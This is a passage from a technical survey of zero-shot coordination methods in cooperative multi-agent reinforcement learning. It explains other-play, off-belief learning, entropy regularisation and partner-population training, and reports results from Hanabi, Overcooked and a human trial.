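A symmetry also relabels a policy. If π₂ pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π₂) pulls lever 7. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), whereas other-play looks for the pair with the highest

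J_OP(π) = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ, each symmetry being equally likely.

Each player gets its own shuffled version of the game in every training episode. In Hanabi, one player may see a red card where the other sees a blue one, so the two can't learn a code in which red means one thing and blue another.

The formula shows why other-play chooses the 0.9 lever. Let p be the probability that the first player pulls one of the nine 1.0 levers, and q the same probability for the second player. Shuffling spreads q evenly over the nine levers, so whichever of them the first player pulls, the second player matches it with probability q/9. Shuffling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever. Therefore

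J_OP = 1.0 × pq/9 + 0.9 × (1 − p)(1 − q)

If both players always pull a 1.0 lever, their expected payoff is 1/9, or about 0.11. If both always pull the 0.9 lever, it is 0.9, and every other combination of strategies gives less. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and when paired with agents from other runs.

Hu and colleagues also claim that other-play is the best possible "meta-equilibrium" in a larger game where each designer chooses a learning rule. A pair of learning rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer can expect a higher score by switching to another rule. Without shared labels, a learning rule cannot favour one policy over its relabelled versions, so it is equally likely to produce any of them. When two agents meet, each therefore plays a randomly relabelled policy. Only the difference between the two relabellings affects their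 score, so on average they earn exactly J_OP. Other-play maximises that average, so a designer whose partner uses other-play cannot expect a higher score from any other rule.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to both versions of the Simplified Action Decoder, with and without the extra training in predicting which cards are playable or safe to discard. Each row below averages the results of twelve agents, from four network designs with three random seeds each.

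| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly raised the cross-play score while barely lowering the self-play score. But card prediction, which doesn't use symmetries, raised the cross-play score even more on its own, so clashing colour codes were only part of the problem.

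One other-play agent used every colour hint, whatever the colour, to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't prevent this convention, because it treats them all alike, but a stranger would have no reason to expect it. Agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, but cross-play scores fell as the networks grew more complex and learned different strategies. Leaving out the worst agent raises the average cross-play score for other-play alone from 15.32 to 18.28.

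Hu and colleagues also tried level-k reasoning, cognitive hierarchies and training with a population of partners, but none of these produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising because all three methods would also fail in the lever game.

### When other-play leaves a tie

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can have several best policies, even when relabelled versions count as the same policy, whereas the argument for the meta-equilibrium assumes there is only one. They first formalized the idea of designers without shared labels as the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives a randomly relabelled copy of the same task, trains a joint policy on it and keeps one agent. The agents then play the original task together. The goal is to find the learning algorithm that gives the highest reward when every designer uses it.

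Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. Nothing distinguishes the levers at the start, so both players choose at random and match half the time. If they don't match, they have learned nothing that helps them coordinate, so they choose at random again. If they do match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever.

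Either plan earns an average of 0 in the first round. In the second round it earns 1 if the players matched and 0 on average if they didn't, so the total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, the best that other-play can achieve. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always choose differently after a match, and the total falls to ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −½. If half of all training runs learn to repeat and half learn to switch, partners from separate runs average 0.

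Relabelling can't reveal the conflict because swapping the names of the levers leaves both "repeat" and "switch" unchanged. An agent that repeats therefore never meets one that switches during training. In the experiments, other-play learned the two plans about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties of this kind, rather than poor optimisation, may explain why other-play alone still scored about 8 points less in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

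The tie occurs only with exactly two levers. With three, players who pulled the same lever can't agree on which of the other two to switch to, so repeating is the only good plan. Players who pulled different levers can both move to the one that neither has pulled. *Expected Return Symmetries* uses the three-lever game as an example that other-play solves.

Treutlein and colleagues repair other-play by adding a tie-breaking function, which scores every policy so that all designers can choose the same one. In their implementation, a designer trains up to 32 policies with other-play. A neural network with random weights then scores each course of play, and the designer keeps the policy with the highest average score. To make the scores independent of labels, the program first replaces the labels in each course of play with numbers in order of appearance, so that "left, left" and "right, right"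 both become "0, 0". Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal for the label-free problem, and in their experiments it brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

The repair works only if all designers use the same tie-breaking function, including the same random weights. This requires an arbitrary agreement in advance, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. Designers could instead share a natural preference, such as one for simpler plans, which would favour repeating. But in another example, no tie-breaking function gives a sensible result. One player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. The best other-play policies use this difference to decide who changes lever after a miss, although the extra task has nothing to do with that choice. It would be more sensible for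 both players to choose at random again, but this earns less, so an optimal solution to the label-free problem never learns it.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that their own formal problem didn't capture the aim of zero-shot coordination. They proposed letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they didn't formalize the new rule.

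### Building the symmetry into the network

Other-play encourages an agent to respect symmetries but doesn't guarantee that it will. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, guaranteed it by changing the network. A policy is equivariant if relabelling the situation relabels its action in the same way. An equivariant Hanabi player who would hint red in some situation would hint blue if red and blue changed places. If x is everything an agent has seen and done so far, the condition is

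π(φ(a) | φ(x)) = π(a | x) for every symmetry φ.

Any network f can be made equivariant by averaging. For a set G of symmetries, the new network is

S(f)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum, over all φ in G, of φ⁻¹( f(φ(x)) )

The program recolours the situation in every way that G allows, runs the network on each version, translates the outputs back into the original colours and averages them. Recolouring the situation beforehand only changes the order in which the same terms are added. This requires G to be a group, meaning that undoing a relabelling in G, or applying two in a row, always gives another relabelling in G.

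Muglich and colleagues used groups of 5 and 10 colour symmetries because averaging over all 120 would have taken a lot of computation. They could also apply the averaging to agents that were already trained. With the group of 10, the cross-play score of ordinary Simplified Action Decoder agents rose from 2.52 to 3.61, and that of agents trained by independent Q-learning, another self-play method, rose from 10.53 to 13.62. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents improved from 15.32 to 16.48, which shows that other-play had not made them fully equivariant. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages reading hidden meanings into a partner's moves, went from 23.77 to 23.89, but the evidence for that gain was weak (p between 0.08 and 0.10).

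These gains are modest compared with the gap that remained, even allowing for the small groups. Equivariance also doesn't guarantee good play, since an agent that acts completely at random is equivariant. Muglich and colleagues point out that averaging can push an agent towards random play if its outputs differ greatly between recolourings.

### Learning which relabellings to use

Other-play needs a list of the task's symmetries, and finding them in a large task may be infeasible. *Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the list with relabellings that the agents learn. These only have to turn the best self-play policies into others that are equally good in self-play, even if they change the task.

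Expected return symmetry is a looser requirement than symmetry of the task. Suppose two players can match on action 0 or on action 1. Matching on 0 gives a reward immediately, while matching on 1 gives the same total reward later. Swapping the actions turns one best convention into the other, so it is an expected return symmetry. It isn't a symmetry of the task, because the two matches lead to different states and give rewards at different times. Training with such swaps prepares an agent for partners whose strategies differ in more than their labels.

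The definition covers only policies that try every action with some probability and favour those with higher expected returns. Without this restriction, a relabelling could be arbitrary in situations that the best policies never reach. To find relabellings in Hanabi, each agent trained six self-play policies and froze them. For each of 64 random swaps of two actions, it then trained a network to relabel the observations so that the frozen policies still scored well. It kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score and trained with other-play, using them in place of the true symmetries.

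The agents learned with IPPO, a standard method in which each agent separately becomes more likely to take actions that earned more reward. Five ordinary IPPO agents averaged 24.04 in self-play and 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries raised the cross-play score to 8.61. The learned relabellings raised it to 21.64, while the self-play score fell only slightly, to 23.74. The 8.61 isn't comparable with Hu and colleagues' 15.32 because the learners were different.

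The method performed much worse in OvercookedV2, a version of Overcooked in which the cooks have different information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores narrowed mainly because the agents became worse at playing with the partners they trained with. The method also fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch".

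### Training with more randomness

A much simpler change can have a larger effect. Programs such as IPPO usually give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, so that they don't settle on a strategy too early. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the policy,

H = −[ π(a₁) log π(a₁) + π(a₂) log π(a₂) + … ]

which is highest when all actions are equally likely. A number α, the entropy coefficient, sets the size of the bonus. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, proved that if α is high enough, training always ends at the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the task.

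When the bonus, α, is very large, every agent ends up acting completely at random, so training has only one possible end point. As α decreases, the end point moves away from pure randomness, but there is still only one as long as α stays above some threshold. Relabelling the task by one of its symmetries doesn't change the task, so it can't change the only end point either, which makes that end point equivariant. An agent near this point may still act so randomly that it scores badly, so Forkel and colleagues made each agent always take its most probable action after training.

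One of their examples has three actions, A, B and C. The players earn 2 if both choose A or both choose B, lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B, and earn 1 if either chooses C. Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so strangers average 0. Once α exceeds a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, all runs learn to choose C and strangers earn 1.

In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared α = 0.01 with α = 0.05 (0.08 for five players). All agents in this table used the same network design.

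| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four players, the larger bonus raised the coordination score from 0.31, a near-total failure, to a near-perfect 24.10, and lowered the self-play score by a quarter of a point. Forkel and colleagues report that the two-player score beat the previous record of 24.30, set by a specialised method. Each average rests on only four or five training runs, and they acknowledge that their usual way of estimating its error treats overlapping pairs of agents as independent. These limitations hardly matter for a gain as large as the four-player one. The result also casts doubt on earlier comparisons in which an ordinary learner was the weak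 baseline, since a different setting might have made it much stronger.

The proof covers less than the experiments suggest because it assumes a policy stored as a table and adjusted continuously along the exact gradient, whereas real programs use neural networks, finite steps and noisy estimates. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to finite, noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake and withdrew that part, though they still believe the result is true. The proof also requires the bonus for randomness to depend only on the current step, as in IPPO. If agents also earn a bonus for reaching situations where they can act more randomly later, they may gain by breaking a symmetry to get there.

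High entropy can also lead all agents to agree on a poor policy. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and minus 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send an "on" or "off" signal without losing points, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The signal doesn't help strangers, who may have learned opposite codes. If Alice has to give up 3 points to show the animal, high-entropy agents learn to show it and score 7. If she has to give up 8, showing it would still score 2, but only if Bob then guesses reliably. During high-entropy training he makes too many random mistakes, so Alice learns to take the 1 point.

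This method fails even in the lever game. In a version from Forkel and colleagues, three options pay 3, 3 and 2 for a match. High-entropy agents split between the first two and average 1.5, although the third would earn them 2 every time. The same thing happens with ten levers. Agents that train with a partner who chooses almost at random favour the nine identical levers, as a level-1 player would, and match about one time in nine. They treat those nine alike but don't take advantage of the tenth being unique. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

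### Giving agents something to agree on

If the options are interchangeable, an agent that treats them alike can only choose among them at random. Two such agents choosing from five identical cards will pick the same one one-fifth of the time, unless something during play makes one card stand out. Some researchers therefore give agents meanings that strangers can share instead of removing labels.

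An action can have a shared meaning because it resembles what it refers to. A person who wants three apples but doesn't speak the seller's language can hold up three fingers. Relabelling the gestures arbitrarily would remove that resemblance. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) described each action to the agents by its features, as they did each observation. In their game, one player knows which of the other's cards is the target and hints at it by showing a card of its own. They found that networks that used attention to process action and observation features together were better at learning intuitive signals, and that the resulting agents could coordinate with people without human training data.

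Agents can also coordinate by using information about where a partner is looking. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) extends other-play with a method called MATE. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the scene. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra input, translated into its own relabelled view of the game. Training also rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next. An object detector, used only in training, keeps attention on things that matter to the task, because two agents could otherwise learn to attend to the same arbitrary patch of background.

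Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE on a card game in which each player sees the same five cards in different positions and colours. The players have seven steps to point at cards and then choose one privately, and they score only if they choose the same card. The other two tests were a foraging game in which two agents must pick each apple together, and an OvercookedV2 kitchen in which only one cook knows the recipe. MATE had the highest cross-play score in all three. But it needs a partner that shares its attention map in a suitable form. Independently trained copies of MATE do this automatically, but an agent from another developer might not.

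### Whether agreement carries over to other partners

The same difficulty affects the cross-play scores of every method in this section. Most of these scores come from agents trained by the same program with different random seeds, which may agree because they share code, a network design or an unnoticed bias. In an extreme case, agents with the same tie-breaking function can coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but the function doesn't help them with a partner that lacks it. Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different entropy coefficients. These agents worked together almost perfectly if both coefficients were high and close to each other, but they still shared a learning algorithm.

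Hu and colleagues defend the test as a first check that is easy to run. If agents from separate runs of the same method can't coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with agents from a different method, let alone with people. They also point out that zero-shot coordination was never meant to guarantee success with arbitrary partners, because it assumes that the partner's designer had the same goal. Treutlein and colleagues add that training agents separately is meant to imitate people who reason independently but share a general approach.

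This is a good reason to reject methods that fail the test, but it doesn't show that a method that passes will work with anyone else. For example, Hu and colleagues used a self-play agent for comparison in their experiment with people. It averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in random seed, but did far worse with human partners.

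## Can agents coordinate without reading intentions into each other's moves?

Agents that treat all colours alike can still invent a private code. The other-play agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" respected Hanabi's symmetries, but its hints would have misled a new partner. Off-belief learning addresses this by training agents to infer nothing from their partners' past moves beyond what those moves directly reveal.

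### How a move comes to mean more than it shows

If a player hints that a card is green, the partner learns that it is green. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, call this grounded information, because a player can deduce it from the rules without guessing what anyone intended. The partner may learn more by asking why the player chose that hint. Suppose a third of the cards are playable, and the player hints at a playable card with probability 0.8 but at any other card with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the green card is playable rises from ⅓ to

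(⅓ × 0.8) / (⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.1) = 0.8

All the extra information comes from the two hinting probabilities, which are set by the player's policy, not by the rules of the game. If the player hinted at random, the probabilities would be equal and the answer would stay at ⅓.

Self-play turns small chance differences in these probabilities into codes. Early in training, one kind of hint may accompany playable cards slightly more often than the others do. The receiver earns more reward by acting on that hint, which gives the sender a reason to use it more consistently. Because these differences vary between runs, so do the codes. Players can also build new codes on existing ones. Once a hint means "play this card", not playing the card can signal that something else is more urgent.

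### A random past and a cooperative future

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) breaks this loop by separating what an agent assumes about the past from what it assumes about the future. The agent interprets every past move as if a fixed policy π₀ had made it, but expects everyone to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. At first, π₀ chooses actions uniformly at random.

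Let τ be the full course of play so far, including whatever is hidden from player i, and let τⁱ be the part that player i has seen. The player's belief is the probability of each possible τ:

B₀(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

Let V₁(τ) be the expected future reward if everyone plays π₁ from τ onwards. The player doesn't know τ, so the value of its position is an average over its belief:

V₀→₁(τⁱ) = E[ V₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from B₀

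The value of taking action a is

Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ) = E[ R(s, a) + V₁(τ′) ], with τ again drawn from B₀

where s is the current state in τ, R is the shared reward and τ′ is the course of play after the action. The new policy then favours actions with higher values:

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp( Q₀→₁(a | τⁱ) / T ) / [ the sum of exp( Q₀→₁(a′ | τⁱ) / T ) over all actions a′ ]

T is a temperature above zero. The closer it is to zero, the more reliably the agent takes the best action.

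If π₀ is random, or otherwise ignores private information, the partner's action probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule, as they did for the random hinter, and only grounded information remains. As T approaches zero, π₁ becomes the best possible grounded policy. An agent with this policy still gives hints, because its partner will take them literally and can make good use of learning that a card is a green 3.

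### The cat, the dog and the barrier

Hu and colleagues tested this in the original version of the cat-and-dog game that Forkel and colleagues later adapted. The animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Alice can signal with a light, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and get 0.5 points.

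In self-play, Alice and Bob used the light as a code and earned 10. Half of the runs produced one code and half the opposite, so agents paired across runs earned either 10 or minus 10.

Working backwards from Bob's choice gives the grounded policy. If Bob sees only the light, he assumes that Alice set it at random, so a guess is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 and he declines for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he guesses correctly for 10. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Agents from all ten runs earned 5 with every partner. This is half of what a pair with a shared code can earn, but far more than the average of about 0 for self-play agents paired with unfamiliar partners.

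The same backward calculation explains why off-belief learning has only one answer. The game has a limited length, and a player's history grows with each step, so no history recurs. At the end, all values are zero because there is no reward left to earn. One step earlier, the values depend only on the belief, which π₀ fixes in advance, and on what π₁ does later, which the calculation has already determined. The temperature formula turns those values into exactly one set of probabilities, giving equally good actions equal chances. Repeating this back to the first move determines the whole policy. Self-play has no such starting point, because what Bob should believe depends on Alice's policy, while what Alice should do depends on Bob's.

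### Levels of off-belief learning in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many possible histories for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues first used games played by π₀ to train a network to predict a player's own cards. To train π₁, they sampled a hand from this network and simulated the player's move and the partner's reply, and π₁ learned from the simulated rewards. They note that giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded beliefs as an input would not stop them from developing conventions.

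The first level scored almost 21 out of 25 without conventions. It played more than 60% of its cards with both colour and rank known. It played many others with only the rank known, usually because the colour didn't matter, as with a 1 at the start of the game.

Each level after the first uses the previous level as its π₀. A level-2 agent therefore assumes that its partner's past moves were sensible rather than random. If the partner passes up an action that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it, whereas a level-1 agent infers nothing. In Hanabi, level-1 agents hint a card's colour or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to reveal a playable card to the partner. Level-2 agents learn to read this order as a further clue. This brings conventions back, but they come from what a sensible literal player would do rather than from accidents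 in training.

| Agent | Self-play, 2 players | Cross-play, 2 players | Self-play, 3 players | Cross-play, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |

The cross-play scores come from teams of agents trained by the same method with different random seeds. Each method had five training runs with two players and ten with three, and each three-player team combined agents from three different runs. Other-play used the same network design. The two methods score similarly in self-play, but in cross-play level 4 scores about 2 points higher with two players and almost 6 points higher with three.

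In theory, independent runs should produce identical policies at every level, but the two-player gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. Higher levels also diverged in the cat-and-dog game. Hu and colleagues attribute that divergence to growing errors, from one level to the next, in beliefs about situations that rarely occur in training. They suggest using a higher temperature or stronger regularisation to fix this.

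### Best responses to a simpler partner

Level-k training also starts from a uniformly random player. Each level learns the best response to the one below or, in a cognitive hierarchy, to a mixture of all the lower levels. Both methods use the same partner policy for past and future moves, so a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random. In the cat-and-dog game, a random Bob earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.17, even when he can see the animal. Alice therefore gains nothing by giving up 5 points to show it to him, and she ends the game for 1 point. In the experiment, the higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy went straight to arbitrary light codes without finding the barrier solution.

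In Hanabi, this makes the first level very weak, scoring about 4 points in self-play, but Cui, Hu and colleagues showed in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2021) that later levels can recover. The usual procedure trains one level and freezes it before training the next. Cui and colleagues instead trained all five levels at the same time, starting from random networks. After every 50 training updates, each level uploaded its current policy to a central server and downloaded the latest version of the level below. Training all five levels took 24 hours, as long as the sequential version spent on one.

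| Level-5 agent | With the level 4 it trained with | With level 4 from other runs | Cross-play at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 22.77 | 17.04 | 17.17 |
| Synchronous | 23.47 | 23.16 | 22.14 |

Both versions did well with their training partners, but the sequential agents had learned the quirks of one frozen policy. They lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with the level 4 agent from their own run and in about 20% with level 4 agents from other runs, though the second figure varied greatly between runs. The synchronous agents lost all three lives in under 1% of games in both cases. When an agent lost its last life, it had usually predicted a gain from playing the card, which suggests it hadn't learned to evaluate that situation.

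A partner that is still learning helps for two reasons. It starts out nearly random and changes as it improves, so the level above sees more situations. Its moves are also harder to interpret. If a policy hints red for a playable card early in training and blue later, an agent that plays with both versions can't rely on either colour and has to use grounded information instead. Cui and colleagues checked this by training networks to predict hidden cards from level-1 play. The prediction error (cross-entropy) was 1.58 for the final policy alone and 1.70 for a mixture of its earlier versions, so the mixture's moves revealed less about the hidden cards.

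They improved the method further by training one more agent alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels, mostly the top two. This agent scored 23.29 in cross-play, close to the 23.76 of off-belief learning. A synchronous cognitive hierarchy scored only 21.42, probably because most of its training partners came from the weak lower levels, whose unreliable play makes hints less useful.

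Which method scores higher depends on the partner. Cui and colleagues also tested agents with two bots that neither method had trained with, one that mainly hints ranks and one that mainly hints colours. Level 4 of off-belief learning scored 21.78 with the colour bot but 14.46 with the rank bot, while the extra best-response agent scored about 17 with each. From level 2 to level 4, off-belief learning's score in cross-play between seeds rose, but its score with the rank bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. A higher cross-play score can therefore come partly from conventions that other partners don't share.

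### What grounded play gives up

Taking moves literally lowers the score by 5 points in the cat-and-dog game and by about 3 at the first level in Hanabi. Higher levels recover most of the loss in Hanabi, but Muglich and colleagues object that limiting the depth of reasoning still rules out a large class of behaviours. They also question whether agents need to avoid conventions at all, and propose that agents learn to interpret unfamiliar ones instead. Hu and colleagues concede that off-belief learning doesn't capture how people adapt to each other and introduce new conventions within a single game.

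Off-belief learning also fails in the lever game. The proof of uniqueness assumes that players take turns. If both pull a lever at once, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can restore the guarantee by having one player choose first and hiding the choice from the other. But the second player then assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so each of the nine identical levers has an expected payoff of 1/10 × 1.0 = 0.1, and the tenth has 1/10 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second player picks one of the nine at random, the first player expects this and does the same, and they match one time in nine. The policy is unique and every run finds it, but it earns no more than self-play agents do when paired with strangers.

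*Expected Return Symmetries* describes a similar failure in the three-lever, two-round game that other-play solves. Off-belief agents choose at random in both rounds. By the second round, they have seen each other's first choice, but they assume the partner's hidden second choice is random, so they learn nothing about it from the first.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Each level needs its own belief network and policy, trained in order. Hu and colleagues used 40 processor cores and three graphics processors, plus one or two more for the belief network. The program must also be able to restart the game from imagined hands, which k-level training doesn't require. Forkel and colleagues later scored 24.45 in two-player cross-play by raising the entropy bonus of an ordinary learner, without belief networks or levels.

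### Moves that only make sense as messages

Some useful moves work only because the partner reads an intention into them. In an emergency call in Oregon, the caller ordered a pizza and, when the dispatcher said it was the wrong number, insisted that it wasn't. The dispatcher realised that the caller was in danger and couldn't speak freely. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (Hu, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) calls such a move a self-explaining deviation, a departure from normal behaviour that looks like a mistake and prompts the partner to work out what unusual situation would make it sensible.

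Their definition starts from a blueprint, a policy that both players know they normally follow. Alice makes an unexpected move and Bob responds with one of his own. Three conditions must hold:

1. Given what Alice knows, the two moves together promise at least as much reward as the blueprint.
2. Alice's move is very unlikely under the blueprint.
3. Bob can choose his response from common knowledge and Alice's move alone.

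In their example, Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands below beside a lever. The lever releases either a trampoline, which would catch Alice if she jumped, or a tiger, which would eat Bob. Only Alice knows which. Doing nothing is an equilibrium, because Alice shouldn't jump unless Bob will pull the lever, and Bob shouldn't pull it without a reason. But if Alice jumps, Bob can infer that the lever releases the trampoline, since she would never jump otherwise. If Bob treats her jump as random, he learns nothing about the lever. Basing his beliefs on the blueprint doesn't help much either, because Alice never jumps under the blueprint, whatever the lever does.

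Standard training rarely finds the solution. MAPPO, a common method, found it in only 2 of 20 runs, and QMIX, another common method, found it in none of 24.

Hanabi players use a move of this kind called the finesse. Suppose the red stack stands at 1, the second player has just drawn the red 2 and the third player holds the red 3. The first player gives the third a hint that normally means "play this card". The second player sees that the red 3 would fail, concludes that their own new card must be the red 2, and plays it without any hint about it. The third player can then play the red 3, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

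Hu and colleagues looked for positions in 1,000 three-player games where a finesse was possible, forced the first two players to make their moves and checked whether the third would complete it. Agents trained with level 5 of off-belief learning completed the finesse in 32% of cases, those trained with other-play in 33% and an agent that copied human players in 86%. This tests only whether the third player understands the hint, which is easier than starting a finesse. None of the agents trained without human data started one, and the agent that copied human players did so only once in 1,183 opportunities.

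To produce such moves, they wrote a planning program called IMPROVISED. Both players use their shared information to calculate which pair of moves would improve most on the blueprint:

(a₁*, a₂*) = the pair that maximises E[ max( q(s₁, a₁, a₂), q(s₁) ) ]

The average is over s₁, Alice's possible private information. The first q is the expected reward if Alice and Bob make moves a₁ and a₂ and then return to the blueprint, and the second is the expected reward if they never leave it. The formula takes the maximum because Alice can choose to deviate only when doing so helps. On the balcony, the trampoline has a probability of 0.1 and a safe descent is worth 1, so "jump, then pull" is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

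IMPROVISED made a finesse in 51 of 200 positions where the human imitator would complete one. A version that maximised the probability of an improvement, rather than the average size of the improvement, made 62. An earlier search program that changes only one player's move made 15. Over full games, IMPROVISED raised the imitator's average score from 17.8 to 23.54.

The calculation requires many simulated games at each move, and it doesn't determine Bob's move if several responses are equally good. Above all, it works only if the partners know each other's normal policy and calculate the same deviation from it. Strangers who have never agreed on a normal policy can't easily recognise a deviation from it.

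## Does practice with many different partners prepare an agent for a new one?

Other-play and off-belief learning restrict the conventions that an agent can form. A designer can instead train an agent with many partners who follow different conventions, in the hope that a stranger will resemble some of them. The usual recipe starts with a population of n partners, ρ₁ to ρₙ, which the designer freezes so that they stop learning. The designer then trains one agent as a best response to the whole population, looking for the policy π that maximises

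[ J(π, ρ₁) + J(π, ρ₂) + … + J(π, ρₙ) ] / n

The agent usually has to work out during play which partner it has. In the ten-lever game it has no time to do so, and even after practice with self-play partners it matches only about one new partner in nine. In a longer game, an agent with a memory can watch its partner and adjust, for example by walking clockwise around the kitchen if the other cook does.

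### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version of this approach called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved three copies of each, for a total of 96 partners: one from before training, one from when the agent earned about half its final reward, and one from the end of training. Different seeds produce agents that break ties differently, and the earlier copies add different levels of skill without extra training, because every run passes through those stages anyway.

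The earlier copies made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game of 540 time steps, across five kitchens. "Varied networks" means the 32 agents also differed in network size and in whether they had a memory.

| Test partner | Finished agents only | Finished agents, varied networks | All three copies | All three copies, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
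| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| New self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

The new self-play agents included untrained and half-trained ones, which favours agents that have practised with such partners. But the score also more than doubled with the human proxy, which learned from recordings of people. A fully trained self-play agent rarely stands still or does a job badly, so an agent that practises only with fully trained partners doesn't learn what to do when a partner does either. Strouse and colleagues found that people stood still much of the time.

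Training with copies from more runs helped up to a point. Paired with the human proxy, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with copies from 4 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

### The trial with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States to play online. Each person played 20 one-minute games across the five kitchens, with the kitchens and types of agent in random order, and earned 10 cents for each dish served. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 dishes, or a little over three per game.

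The trial compared Fictitious Co-Play with three other methods: ordinary self-play; population play, in which 32 agents train together in random pairs and tend to settle on the same way of playing; and the method of Carroll and colleagues, which trains an agent with a behaviour-cloned model of people. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups overall than teams with any of the other agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and at least about as many in every kitchen. Leaving out the earlier copies lowered the score with people too.

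People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, but their preference for it over the agent trained with human data was barely significant (p = 0.047). The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests that it and its partner got in each other's way less. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

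The agent trained with human data had little to learn from, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games of 1,200 time steps in each kitchen and used half of the recordings for the human proxy. Their trial is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but weaker evidence of how useful a large set of recordings would be. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

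### When every seed learns the same strategy

Different seeds can break ties differently, but every run maximises the same reward, so none is likely to learn a strategy that earns less, such as pulling the 0.9 lever.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so self-play agents make only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might collect only tomatoes, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent then disrupts their plan because it has never practised with anyone who cooks that way. Training with saved earlier copies of its partners doesn't solve this if those half-trained copies were also learning to make onion soup.

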